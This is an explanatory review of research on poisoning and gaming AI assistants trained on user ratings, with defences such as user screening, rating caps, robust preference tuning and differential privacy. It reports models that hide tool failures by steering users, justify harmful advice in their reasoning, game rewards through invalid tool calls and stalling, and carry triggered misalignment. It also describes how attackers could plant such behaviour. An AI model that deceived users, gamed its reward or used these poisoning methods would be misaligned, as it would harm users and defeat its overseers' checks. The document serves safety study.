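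In the booking setting, the filter led the assistant to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and start talking users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. The filter struggled to recognise this steering as deception, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Users who decide not to travel may never learn that the tool failed, whereas those who wrongly think they have a flight will eventually find out.

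Standard tests did little to reveal the harm after training. The researchers ran two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on the trained models. Scores often changed little even when all users had been gameable, and the therapy assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The test prompts contained none of the clues that triggered its harmful answers. Another language model could recognise openly harmful replies, but only if it read conversations like those used in training, which an outside evaluator usually can't obtain.

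Reading the model's reasoning could also mislead an operator. When the researchers asked a trained therapy assistant to write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it wrote that a struggling restaurant owner needed methamphetamine to keep his job. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches an answer, but an operator who searched it for ill intent would usually find expressions of concern for the user's welfare.

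All of these results come from simulated users, and a gullible patient played by a small language model may behave differently from a real one. The booking tool failed every time, and in the setting about risky advice, users who took the risk had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They also chose the 2% figure themselves, rather than estimating how many real users are gameable. Meta and OpenAI combine user feedback with other rewards, which would probably limit the worst behaviour. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators, though with less at stake. The simulations are good evidence that a model can learn to find and exploit a small group of users when something identifies them, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens on a live service.

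### Whether real users expose cheating

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, is more hopeful about training on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, this training made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and made dissatisfied replies from users 3.13% less common.

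Composer also learned to exploit its reward in at least two ways. Composer calls tools to do things like read files, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The reward also depended partly on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

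Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is more likely in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. But real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly measures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

The argument is reasonable for faults that get in the user's way, because a programmer whose tests fail will notice within minutes. But Cursor's own examples only partly support it. The company says it caught the unnecessary questions through monitoring rather than complaints, and it does not explain how it found the broken tool calls.

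User feedback is a much weaker check on faults the user can't see. Code that turns off a security check may run well, and the user may keep it for years. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, long before anyone is likely to exploit the flaw. *LLM Hypnosis* also found that insecure code was the easiest content to plant through ratings.

Some users sincerely give harmful answers high ratings because those are the answers they wanted. Someone who asks for threatening messages and gets them has no reason to complain or report a problem, and neither does someone who uses the assistant for therapy and is told that one more drink is fine. The reward accurately reflects what these users want, so training the assistant to increase it makes the answers worse. The recipient of the messages, the drinker's family, or the user a month later could object, but none of them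 rates the answer.

Rapid updates leave less time to notice such a change by other means. OpenAI needed about two days after the release to conclude that GPT-4o's behaviour was unacceptable. At its fastest pace, Cursor could release nine new versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. Frequent updates also let developers correct a problem quickly, but only once someone has noticed it.

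### Telling attackers from sincere users

An adversarial user and a gameable user differ in intent, but a single rating doesn't reveal intent. If both give a thumbs-up to the same bad tip about bleach, the operator stores two identical records, and training adjusts the weights in the same way for each. Williams and colleagues therefore list deliberate poisoning as one possible source of the feedback they simulated, along with a liking for validation, short-sightedness, and not knowing what the assistant did out of the user's view.

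Counting the bad ratings doesn't reveal whether they came mainly from adversarial users or sincere ones either. Suppose 2% of users are sincere but gameable, 0.1% are adversarial, and both groups see harmful answers equally often and approve of every one they rate. If everyone rates at the same pace, adversarial users supply about 5% of the bad ratings. If adversarial users rate one answer in ten while gameable users rate one in a thousand, adversarial users supply 83%.

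An operator learns more from looking at many ratings together than from any single one. The method in *LLM Hypnosis* produces similar prompts with upvotes for the same planted answer. Gameable users are mostly unconnected, ask in their own words, and rate other kinds of answers too. A later angry message, such as "why did you let me send that?", also suggests that an earlier thumbs-up was sincere.

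None of these clues is reliable. An attacker can have a language model reword each prompt and can rate ordinary answers honestly as cover. Sincere users can look organised if a popular forum recommends a prompt to thousands of them on the same day. Users who have come to believe something false show no regret. Some people fall into both groups, like the user who sincerely liked the threatening messages. In their accounts, the operators don't report how well they can separate attackers from sincere users. Meta's safety classifier could not have separated the two groups even if it had worked better, because it checked for unsafe content, which both groups reward.

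Attackers and gameable users can also reinforce each other. Attackers need fewer ratings where honest users disagree, and gameable users add to that disagreement. Attackers who knew which harmful answers people already liked could concentrate on those.

For some decisions, the operator doesn't need to distinguish attackers from sincere raters. A safety reward that marks down the bleach tip counteracts high ratings from both. The difference matters when the operator bans accounts or limits their influence. Banning an attacker makes sense, but banning someone who rated a chatbot highly for encouraging their addiction punishes a person the chatbot harmed. A cap on ratings per account restrains a few busy attackers, but on a service with a million users it would do nothing about 20,000 gameable people who each leave one sincere thumbs-up.

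## How a lesson from a few conversations spreads

The scope of a learned change is the range of requests it affects, compared with the range on which training rewarded it. Suppose users reward an assistant for the bad tip about bleach and vinegar. It may then repeat the tip only when asked about that mixture, become careless about household chemicals in general, or even start giving bad advice on unrelated subjects. The same ratings could lead to any of these outcomes, which would put very different numbers of people at risk.

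Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measure scope by training a model under one system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and testing it under others:

narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

If a habit appears in 60% of replies under the training prompt and 5% elsewhere, its narrowness is 55 percentage points. A common habit with a narrowness near zero has spread everywhere.

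### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI has described how a harmless habit spread in a real product. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the model was using goblins in metaphors often enough for OpenAI to investigate again.

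One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy", with instructions to be a playful and wise mentor. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. These were relative increases, so if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy replies, they might also have tripled elsewhere, from 0.013% to 0.039%. By Zhao and colleagues' measure, most of the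 habit stayed with the Nerdy personality, though some of it reached people who had never chosen it.

OpenAI attributes the wider spread to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model wrote more of these answers as training continued. OpenAI then used some of the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

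Training a model on earlier outputs can spread a habit to new contexts if those outputs are separated from the context that produced them. Suppose an operator pooled all of ChatGPT's responses from that time, removed the labels showing which personality was in use, and trained a new model to imitate them. The new model would mention goblins about three times as often as the old one did without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI didn't say whether the outputs it reused had lost the Nerdy prompt, or how much of the spread came from reuse.

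OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also gave GPT-5.5 an instruction, which became public when OpenAI published the system prompt of its coding agent, Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the prompt twice instructed the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

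OpenAI's own reward caused this habit, not hostile users, so the case is not evidence that an outside group could do the same. It does show that a reward given under one optional setting can change answers for people who never chose that setting, and that the change can outlast the setting. If users' ratings had favoured the same answers, the later steps of the loop would presumably have worked the same way. A harmful habit would probably spread less easily, because safety rewards and filters work against it, whereas OpenAI mentions nothing in its training that penalized references to goblins.

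### Narrow training that causes broad harm

Some harmful lessons spread to subjects unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on the risky financial advice that Clarke and colleagues used had a similar effect.

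*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on the model's internal activity. It identifies a pattern that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. A language model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers, acting more like a bad character is an easy way to make those answers more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

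The effect also appears when the model is trained only on scores. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one field, such as car maintenance. The model became misaligned on other subjects too, and the effect was stronger in a version that had never had safety training. This method resembles learning from users' ratings more than fine-tuning on written examples does. However, the grader consistently rewarded wrong answers, as if every rater were hostile.

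### How much bad data it takes

Several studies have varied the share of harmful examples in fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues mixed bad answers with good ones in the same field, while Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical advice to general instruction data and tested whether small models would lie under pressure or contradict their own reasoning.

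| Study | Harmful data | Test | Share of harmful data at which the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong health advice | General questions | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | General questions | 75% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | General questions | Little or no effect up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | The same questions, with the answer formatted as code | 5% |
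| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical advice | Lying under pressure (Qwen2.5-7B) | 1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical advice | Contradicting its own reasoning (Llama 3.1-8B) | About 30% |

The threshold depends heavily on the test. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o models gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions such as how to make money quickly. When a system prompt asked for answers as Python code, 22.3% were misaligned. Raising the share of insecure code to 90% increased that figure only to 25.0%. The ordinary conversations in the training data had mostly hidden the misalignment unless a prompt resembled the insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona pattern inside the model became more active with 5% bad data, while their standard test still showed no misalignment.

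The low thresholds in Hu and colleagues' study are less convincing. When 1% of the data was wrong medical advice, honesty fell by 25% in Qwen but by only 8% in Llama. Llama's results on the deception test also went up and down as the share of bad data changed, and the model was less deceptive with 5% bad data than with none. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a steadier pattern, in which cleaner data made learned dishonesty less severe but did not remove it.

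The effect of bad examples also depends on how many there are and which ones, which their share of the data can hide. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, had roughly the same effect, but 1% was too few. One selection of 5% led to misalignment in up to 60% of answers, and another in only 20%. As with the most effective labels to flip under DPO, the most harmful examples differed between models. These small sets contained no good advice, so the experiment doesn't show that 295 examples would be enough in a large mixed dataset.

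Hu and colleagues also tested something closer to an assistant that learns from its users. Language models played people talking to a chatbot therapist and rated its replies. Some of these simulated users were "biased", for example by wanting approval to start drinking again. The researchers trained the therapist on the conversations with the highest ratings. The trained model was deceptive in 27.9% of tests with no biased users, 30.5% with 10% biased users, 28.8% with 20%, and 36.5% with only biased users. When the researchers used KTO to train on both high and low ratings, the rate was 31.1% with 10% biased users and 32.2% with only biased users. Biased users probably did make the model less honest, but the differences at 10% and 20% are small and uneven, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

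In the earlier example of a service with a million users, adversarial users who rated one answer in ten supplied about 9% of the ratings. That is below the 25% at which models trained on bad health advice showed misalignment on general questions, but above the 5% at which models trained on insecure code showed it when given a matching cue. The comparison is rough because those thresholds come from training on complete harmful answers, and a thumbs-up is a weaker training signal.

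Emergent misalignment may also be unstable. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it from a model trained on insecure code by using 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternated between harmful and good training data and found that the model became misaligned and recovered again. It concludes that both changes depend on the distribution of the data and may be brittle and superficial. This is some reassurance for an operator that keeps training on good data. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the models seemed aligned on general questions and still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions that included the coding prompt.

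### Why some lessons stay confined

A harmful lesson may instead affect only the users who reward it, as with Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, where notes about each user served as a cue. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that a reliable cue is enough to confine the harmful behaviour, even without good examples in the training data. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on harmful medical answers that always came with a cue. The model gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time with the cue and never without it. Adding various amounts of harmless data changed these rates only slightly.

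The cue can be an ordinary subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave harmful answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none from someone bored on a road trip. The bad behaviour extended beyond recipes, and the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry. A lesson can therefore apply to few requests and still produce many kinds of harm when it does apply.

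A model can also learn less from a bad answer when the user's request explains it. Betley and colleagues tested this with the same insecure code but had the users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The resulting models gave normal answers to general questions. In later tests by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned teaching materials, while GPT-4o models hardly ever did. These results suggest that an adversarial user who openly demands threatening messages mainly teaches the assistant to comply with such demands. A user who rewards a bad answer to an innocent question about bleach may put other users in more danger, because the question doesn't explain the answer.

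Zhao and colleagues propose that a lesson spreads further when the model is acting more like its usual self during training. They suggest that every role a model plays draws on a shared default character, so changing the default changes every role. They trained 120 small models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. Before training, they compared the model's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no special prompt. The more the two differed, the less widely the behaviour later spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

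The researchers then tested whether changing a prompt's distance from the default would change how widely a lesson spreads. They trained a model to answer ordinary web text under a "Playful Mentor" prompt just as it would without one. When they later taught it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt, the narrowness of the cheating was about zero, compared with 18.5 points without the earlier training. For goblins, the narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so closeness to the default does not fully explain how widely a lesson spreads.

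A model trained to mention goblins only under the playful prompt mostly kept the habit there, which makes it more likely that the habit spread in OpenAI's models through reused outputs or repeated rounds of training. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, and its later goblin training spread almost completely beyond the prompt used, with the gap falling from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Most people use an assistant without a special personality, so if the theory is right, lessons from their ratings should spread further than lessons from ratings of an optional personality. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts, so it is unclear whether the same holds for the subject or tone of a conversation.

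### Training that limits the scope of a lesson

The most direct way to limit a lesson's scope is to penalize changes outside it. Zhao and colleagues do this with persona-preserving regularization:

total loss = loss on the new lesson + difference from the original model under the default prompt

The researchers tested the penalty on models that had learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt close to the default. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. With the penalty, the figures were 61.0% and 4.5%.

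The penalty also reduced reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader that accepted the model's own tests. After normal training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, including under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% and kept most of the improvement in its real solutions.

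The method would be harder to apply for an operator that learns from users. The operator would need to know which context each lesson belongs to, and most ratings come from conversations under the default prompt, so a penalty on changing the default would hold back useful lessons along with harmful ones. In Zhao and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the penalty reduced bad behaviour when the trigger was absent but left it about as common when the trigger was present, which would make a backdoor harder to notice.

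In inoculation prompting, the operator instead adds an instruction during training that asks for or allows the bad behaviour, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction. The operator then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic reported that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues found that similar instructions could bring the behaviour back. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies, but with it the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, sometimes had this effect.

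*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a specially trained label that ordinary typed text can't reproduce. This worked fairly well for models trained on reward hacks, and no typed prompt brought much of that behaviour back. But on a separate set of coding tests, a typed description of the cheating still brought it back in two of three models. The method failed on two other tasks, and in one of them, models trained with the label agreed with users' wrong answers more often than models trained with an ordinary inoculation prompt.

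These methods give a whole batch of training data the same scope. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SLIFT, that instead sets the scope of each piece of feedback separately. SLIFT splits a user's message into separate points and compares each with the original request. Suppose someone asks for a two-sentence answer about bleach and vinegar, gets a full page, and replies that it is too long, that a comparison with cooking would help, and that they would also like a poem. SLIFT labels the point about length "Fix" because every good answer to the original request must be two sentences long. It labels the comparison "Spec" because only some good answers would include one. The poem is a separate request, so SLIFT labels it "Null" and learns nothing from it.

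SLIFT then trains two small sets of additional weights. The first learns the Fixes and writes the assistant's default answer. The second learns from the Specs when to change that answer further, and otherwise leaves it alone. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, this raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 49.8 to 53.2. When the researchers used the same weights for Fixes and Specs, the score was 51.1, which supports keeping them separate. Real feedback was harder to use, with nothing to learn in about 38% of the points SLIFT extracted from real conversations, compared with about 26% in the simulated ones.

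Li and colleagues didn't test SLIFT against hostile users. SLIFT's second set of weights responds to the request and the answer, not to who is asking, so a preference learned from a small group can still affect other people with similar requests. A false correction, such as a user's claim that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix, could do more damage because SLIFT trains anything it labels a Fix into everyone's default answers. SLIFT relies on the original model to label the feedback. That model would probably reject the bleach claim if it had learned that the mixture releases chlorine gas, but SLIFT is most likely to accept false corrections on subjects the model has learned little about.

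## Limiting any group's influence on training

SLIFT determines how widely a piece of feedback should apply, but it doesn't limit how much feedback one group can supply. Operators can set such limits before or during training, and can also reject harmful lessons no matter who supplied them. Several of these defences have mathematical guarantees, but most of the guarantees weaken quickly as the number of attackers grows.

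### Screening out suspect users

In 2022, Ju and colleagues at Meta tested whether a model can learn from users when many of them lie. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, a small classifier learns to separate safe messages from unsafe ones. Its training data comes from simulated users, who each supply about ten labelled messages. Honest users label everything correctly. In the basic attack, half of the users are trolls who give the wrong label 80% of the time.

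In the most successful defence, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. If a user's labels disagreed with the predictions too often, the researchers removed all of that user's data. From the remaining users, they removed only the individual examples whose labels disagreed. The table gives the final classifier's error rate with this defence, with only the user removal, with only the example removal, and with perfect knowledge of which data to remove.

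| Users | No defence | Remove examples | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Half give wrong labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Half mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half submit only disguised unsafe text, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined defence cut the error from 31% to 12%. Removing whole users was less effective by itself because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels.

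The trolls in the last row submitted unsafe text without obvious warning signs, such as swear words, and marked it safe. Every version of this defence did worse against them than no defence. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because nobody in the data labels such text correctly, which would make the comparison model unlikely to contradict the trolls' labels. An attacker who gives a thumbs-up to plausible bad advice on a subject that few honest people rate would have the same advantage.

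Each training set in these experiments had only 200 messages, representing about 20 users, half of them trolls. A real operator would have far more data, which should improve the comparison model. But a far smaller share of its users would be attackers, so most suspicious-looking users would be honest. Even with half the users trolling, only 54% of the examples that the combined defence removed were troll examples. The researchers also tried a softer version on 527 real messages to the chatbot BlenderBot 3, judging each message partly by the same person's other messages. This identified poor messages more accurately than judging each one separately, but they did not train a model on the result.

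Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe a newer way to screen people who choose between two answers. The operator takes the two answers from models of different strength. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while careless users choose at random:

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often careful people prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an η of 0.2 does so about 55% of the time. Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 choices each, dropped the 20% who seemed least attentive, and trained a model with DPO on the rest. The model's win rate against the original was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than when they kept all 400 users. When both answers came from the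 same model, the filter made no difference, because careful and careless users' choices then looked alike.

This method catches careless users but would miss one who lies selectively. Suppose an attacker chooses honestly in 45 comparisons and picks the weaker model's answer in the five that matter. The attacker will pick the stronger model about 67% of the time, compared with 74% for an honest user. Over 50 choices, chance alone typically moves an honest user's figure by about six points, so the attacker's seven-point shortfall could easily pass for bad luck.

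*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) treats this as a general flaw in giving each rater a single trust score. Raters may answer honestly on some subjects, such as arithmetic, and strategically on others, such as politics. No statistic computed from the ratings alone can separate these raters from honest ones. The paper proposes auditing some answers against outside evidence to learn where each rater deserves trust. For the bleach question, a chemist could check a sample of the rated answers. However, audits cost money and settle only questions with checkable answers.

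### Caps on each account

An operator can limit how much data it takes from each user without having to judge any of them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a rule that keeps as many examples as possible while using at most b from any one user. Lowering b reduces how much busy accounts contribute, but often makes the dataset smaller and less varied.

In the earlier example of a service with a million users, 1,000 adversarial users who rated every answer supplied half of the week's ratings. If the operator keeps only one rating per account per week, the adversarial users supply 1,000 ratings and everyone else supplies about 9,945, so the adversarial share falls from 50% to about 9%. The cap discards almost no honest ratings, because hardly any honest users rate twice in a week. But if each adversarial user opens ten accounts, their share returns to about 50%. The cap's effectiveness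 therefore depends on how well the operator can prevent people from opening multiple accounts.

A cap also leaves people free to choose what they rate. If the 1,000 capped users all rate answers about household chemicals, they still supply about 91% of the ratings on that subject. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows how much it can matter who rates which subject, even when everybody is honest. The experiment used recorded judgements of whether a chatbot's responses were safe. In two versions, which divided the same data differently, 104 people judged three responses each, and each response received three judgements from a fixed number of men and women. The researchers changed only who judged which response, using each person's past judgements to assign them subjects on which they were likely to be strict.

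The size of the effect varied greatly between divisions of the data. In one, a model trained on the rearranged judgements flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% for a model trained under assignments that ignored past judgements. In another, the figure rose only from 0% to 5%. In a similar test with ratings of danger in traffic videos, the researchers could move the model's scores by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction. Fixing some assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored people's judgements, narrowed the gap between models steered up and models steered down.

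In these experiments, the organisation that collects the judgements controls what gets judged, whereas users of a chat service control this by deciding what to ask and rate. An operator could still apply the remedy by requesting ratings on randomly chosen answers and ignoring all other ratings. If it picked one answer in a thousand and everyone responded, the 1,000 adversarial users would supply about ten of the 110 ratings on household chemicals, or 9% instead of 91%. If only a tenth of honest users responded but all the adversarial users did, the adversarial share would be 50%.

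### Medians and strategic voting

Most training methods pool everyone's ratings, so the result behaves like an average. An operator could instead estimate what each rater wants and take the median, which breaks down only if at least half of the raters lie. Strategyproofness is a separate property. Under a strategyproof method, raters have no reason to lie, because misreporting their preferences can't get them a model they like better.

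Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under two existing methods for combining diverse preferences. Under one of these methods, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else claims to care enormously about a feature that actually matters to no one, and this pulls the learned model towards answers that suit the rater.

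A strategyproof method removes every incentive for raters to lie. In the worst case, any such method gives k raters at most 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would give them, so with ten raters it may achieve only a tenth. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, if no voter can ever gain by lying, then either one fixed voter always gets their way or the rule only ever considers two fixed options, and either kind of rule can serve most people badly.

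Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for every feature, and chooses a model that does well even under cautious assumptions about the estimates. The gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. The distance from the best possible model is at most on the order of

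√(d/k) + κ × k × √(d/n)

where k is the number of raters, n the number of comparisons from each, d the number of features, and κ a measure of how well the comparisons cover the relevant answers. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. With 1,000 raters and ten features, keeping the second term below 1 would take about ten million comparisons per rater, if κ is 1 and constants are ignored. Real methods may do better than such a bound, but it offers nothing to a service whose users leave one rating every few months. An operator would have to treat large groups of users as single raters.

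The theorem also relies on assumptions that an assistant is unlikely to meet. Preferences must be simple weighted sums of known features, and the model must be able to adjust the average level of each feature independently. The theorem addresses only what raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, so it does not specify what share of malicious raters the method can withstand. A rater who wants threatening messages can report that preference truthfully, and the method counts it like any other.

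Medians can also fail over repeated rounds. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies raters who each want the system to adopt their own stated preference. If the system always adopts the median, raters move their answers towards the expected middle to make them more likely to be adopted. The total error can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if one rater was right all along.

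### Preference tuning that tolerates flipped labels

Other defences change the training itself. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes one for DPO, called Trim-K, which assumes that an attacker has reversed at most K of N comparisons. It scores each pair of answers by how far a reversal could push the training. The score depends on how much the two answers differ and is the same whichever answer won. Trim-K then discards the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not they were actually reversed. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

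Whichever pairs the attacker reversed, the direction of training differs from the direction on clean data by at most

(K × δ + S)/N + K × δ/(N − K)

S is the sum of the K highest scores, and δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. The first part of the guarantee limits the error from discarding honest pairs, and the second limits the error from reversed pairs that remain. The guarantee holds for any K smaller than the dataset, but the permitted error grows with K. It fails if the true number of reversed pairs exceeds the operator's K, and if K is too high, the operator discards good data unnecessarily.

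This formula doesn't prove that trimming helps. Without any defence, K reversals can shift the direction of ordinary DPO by at most S/N, calculated from the same scores, which is never more than the bound for Trim-K. The benefit has to come from the data, and trimming works well if a few pairs have very high scores and training on the rest gives much the same result.

The experiments fit that reading. The researchers reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons, which they call a severe stress test, and measured how far the trained model's choices ended up from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the highest-scoring pairs, which are the ones Trim-K discards, Trim-K reduced the distance from 0.155 with ordinary DPO to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target model, trimming did only 9% better than a simpler defence that penalises any large change in the model.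 In tests with fewer reversed pairs, the defence could do more damage than the attack, a serious drawback for an operator worried about a small minority of users. The guarantee also covers only models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, although the paper reports early tests on small models without this restriction.

No single percentage of corrupted feedback is safe for every task. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, show this for a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which rewards are again weighted sums of features. Their attacker sees every reward and can change it before the learner receives it, which is more power than users of an assistant have. In some tasks, the attacker can take control with changes whose total grows more slowly than the length of training, so the average change per episode shrinks towards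 zero. In others, the total has to grow in proportion to the length of training, even against a learner with no defences. The difference depends on which features behaviours share, because the attacker has to make larger changes in total if lowering the reward for good behaviour also lowers the reward for the behaviour the attacker wants. The paper gives a test that distinguishes the two kinds of task, but an assistant is far more complicated than the systems the test covers.

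### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether any particular person's data went into it. It does this by ensuring that no single contribution changes the result much, which also limits what a single attacker can do. Training is ε-differentially private at the level of users if, when one user's data change in any way,

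P(outcome with the changed data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with the original data)

for every possible outcome of training. A smaller ε gives a stricter limit. In a common method, the operator computes how each user's data would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, averages the changes and adds random noise.

If k users work together, the limit applies once for each of them, so the factor becomes e^(kε). With an ε of 0.1, one user can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 1.1, ten users by at most 2.7, and 100 users by at most about 22,000. Suppose that training on honest data alone would have a 0.1% chance of producing a model that regularly recommends bleach and vinegar. Ten colluding users could raise that chance to at most 0.27%. For 100 users the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

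Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) show in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that an attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε training examples to reduce the expected distance from their goal to 1/τ of its original value. With an ε of 0.1, cutting the distance to a tenth takes at least 24 examples. This minimum holds for every possible attack, including unknown ones, and the operator doesn't have to identify any attackers. The attacks that Ma and colleagues built against simple private models worked once the attacker controlled enough examples. The models resisted better than the theory predicted, so the formula may understate the protection.

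The unit of protection matters as much as ε. The guarantee of Ma and colleagues counts examples, so someone who submits 100 ratings counts as 100 attackers. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that its own method similarly protects one prompt, not one person. Chua, Huang and colleagues point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) that most evaluations of language models treat each text as the unit, which protects people unevenly if some contribute more than others. They compare scaling up a guarantee for single examples to cover whole users with limiting each user's total effect during training. Ganesh and Charles describe work at Google on making user-level protection practical for large models in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (2025).

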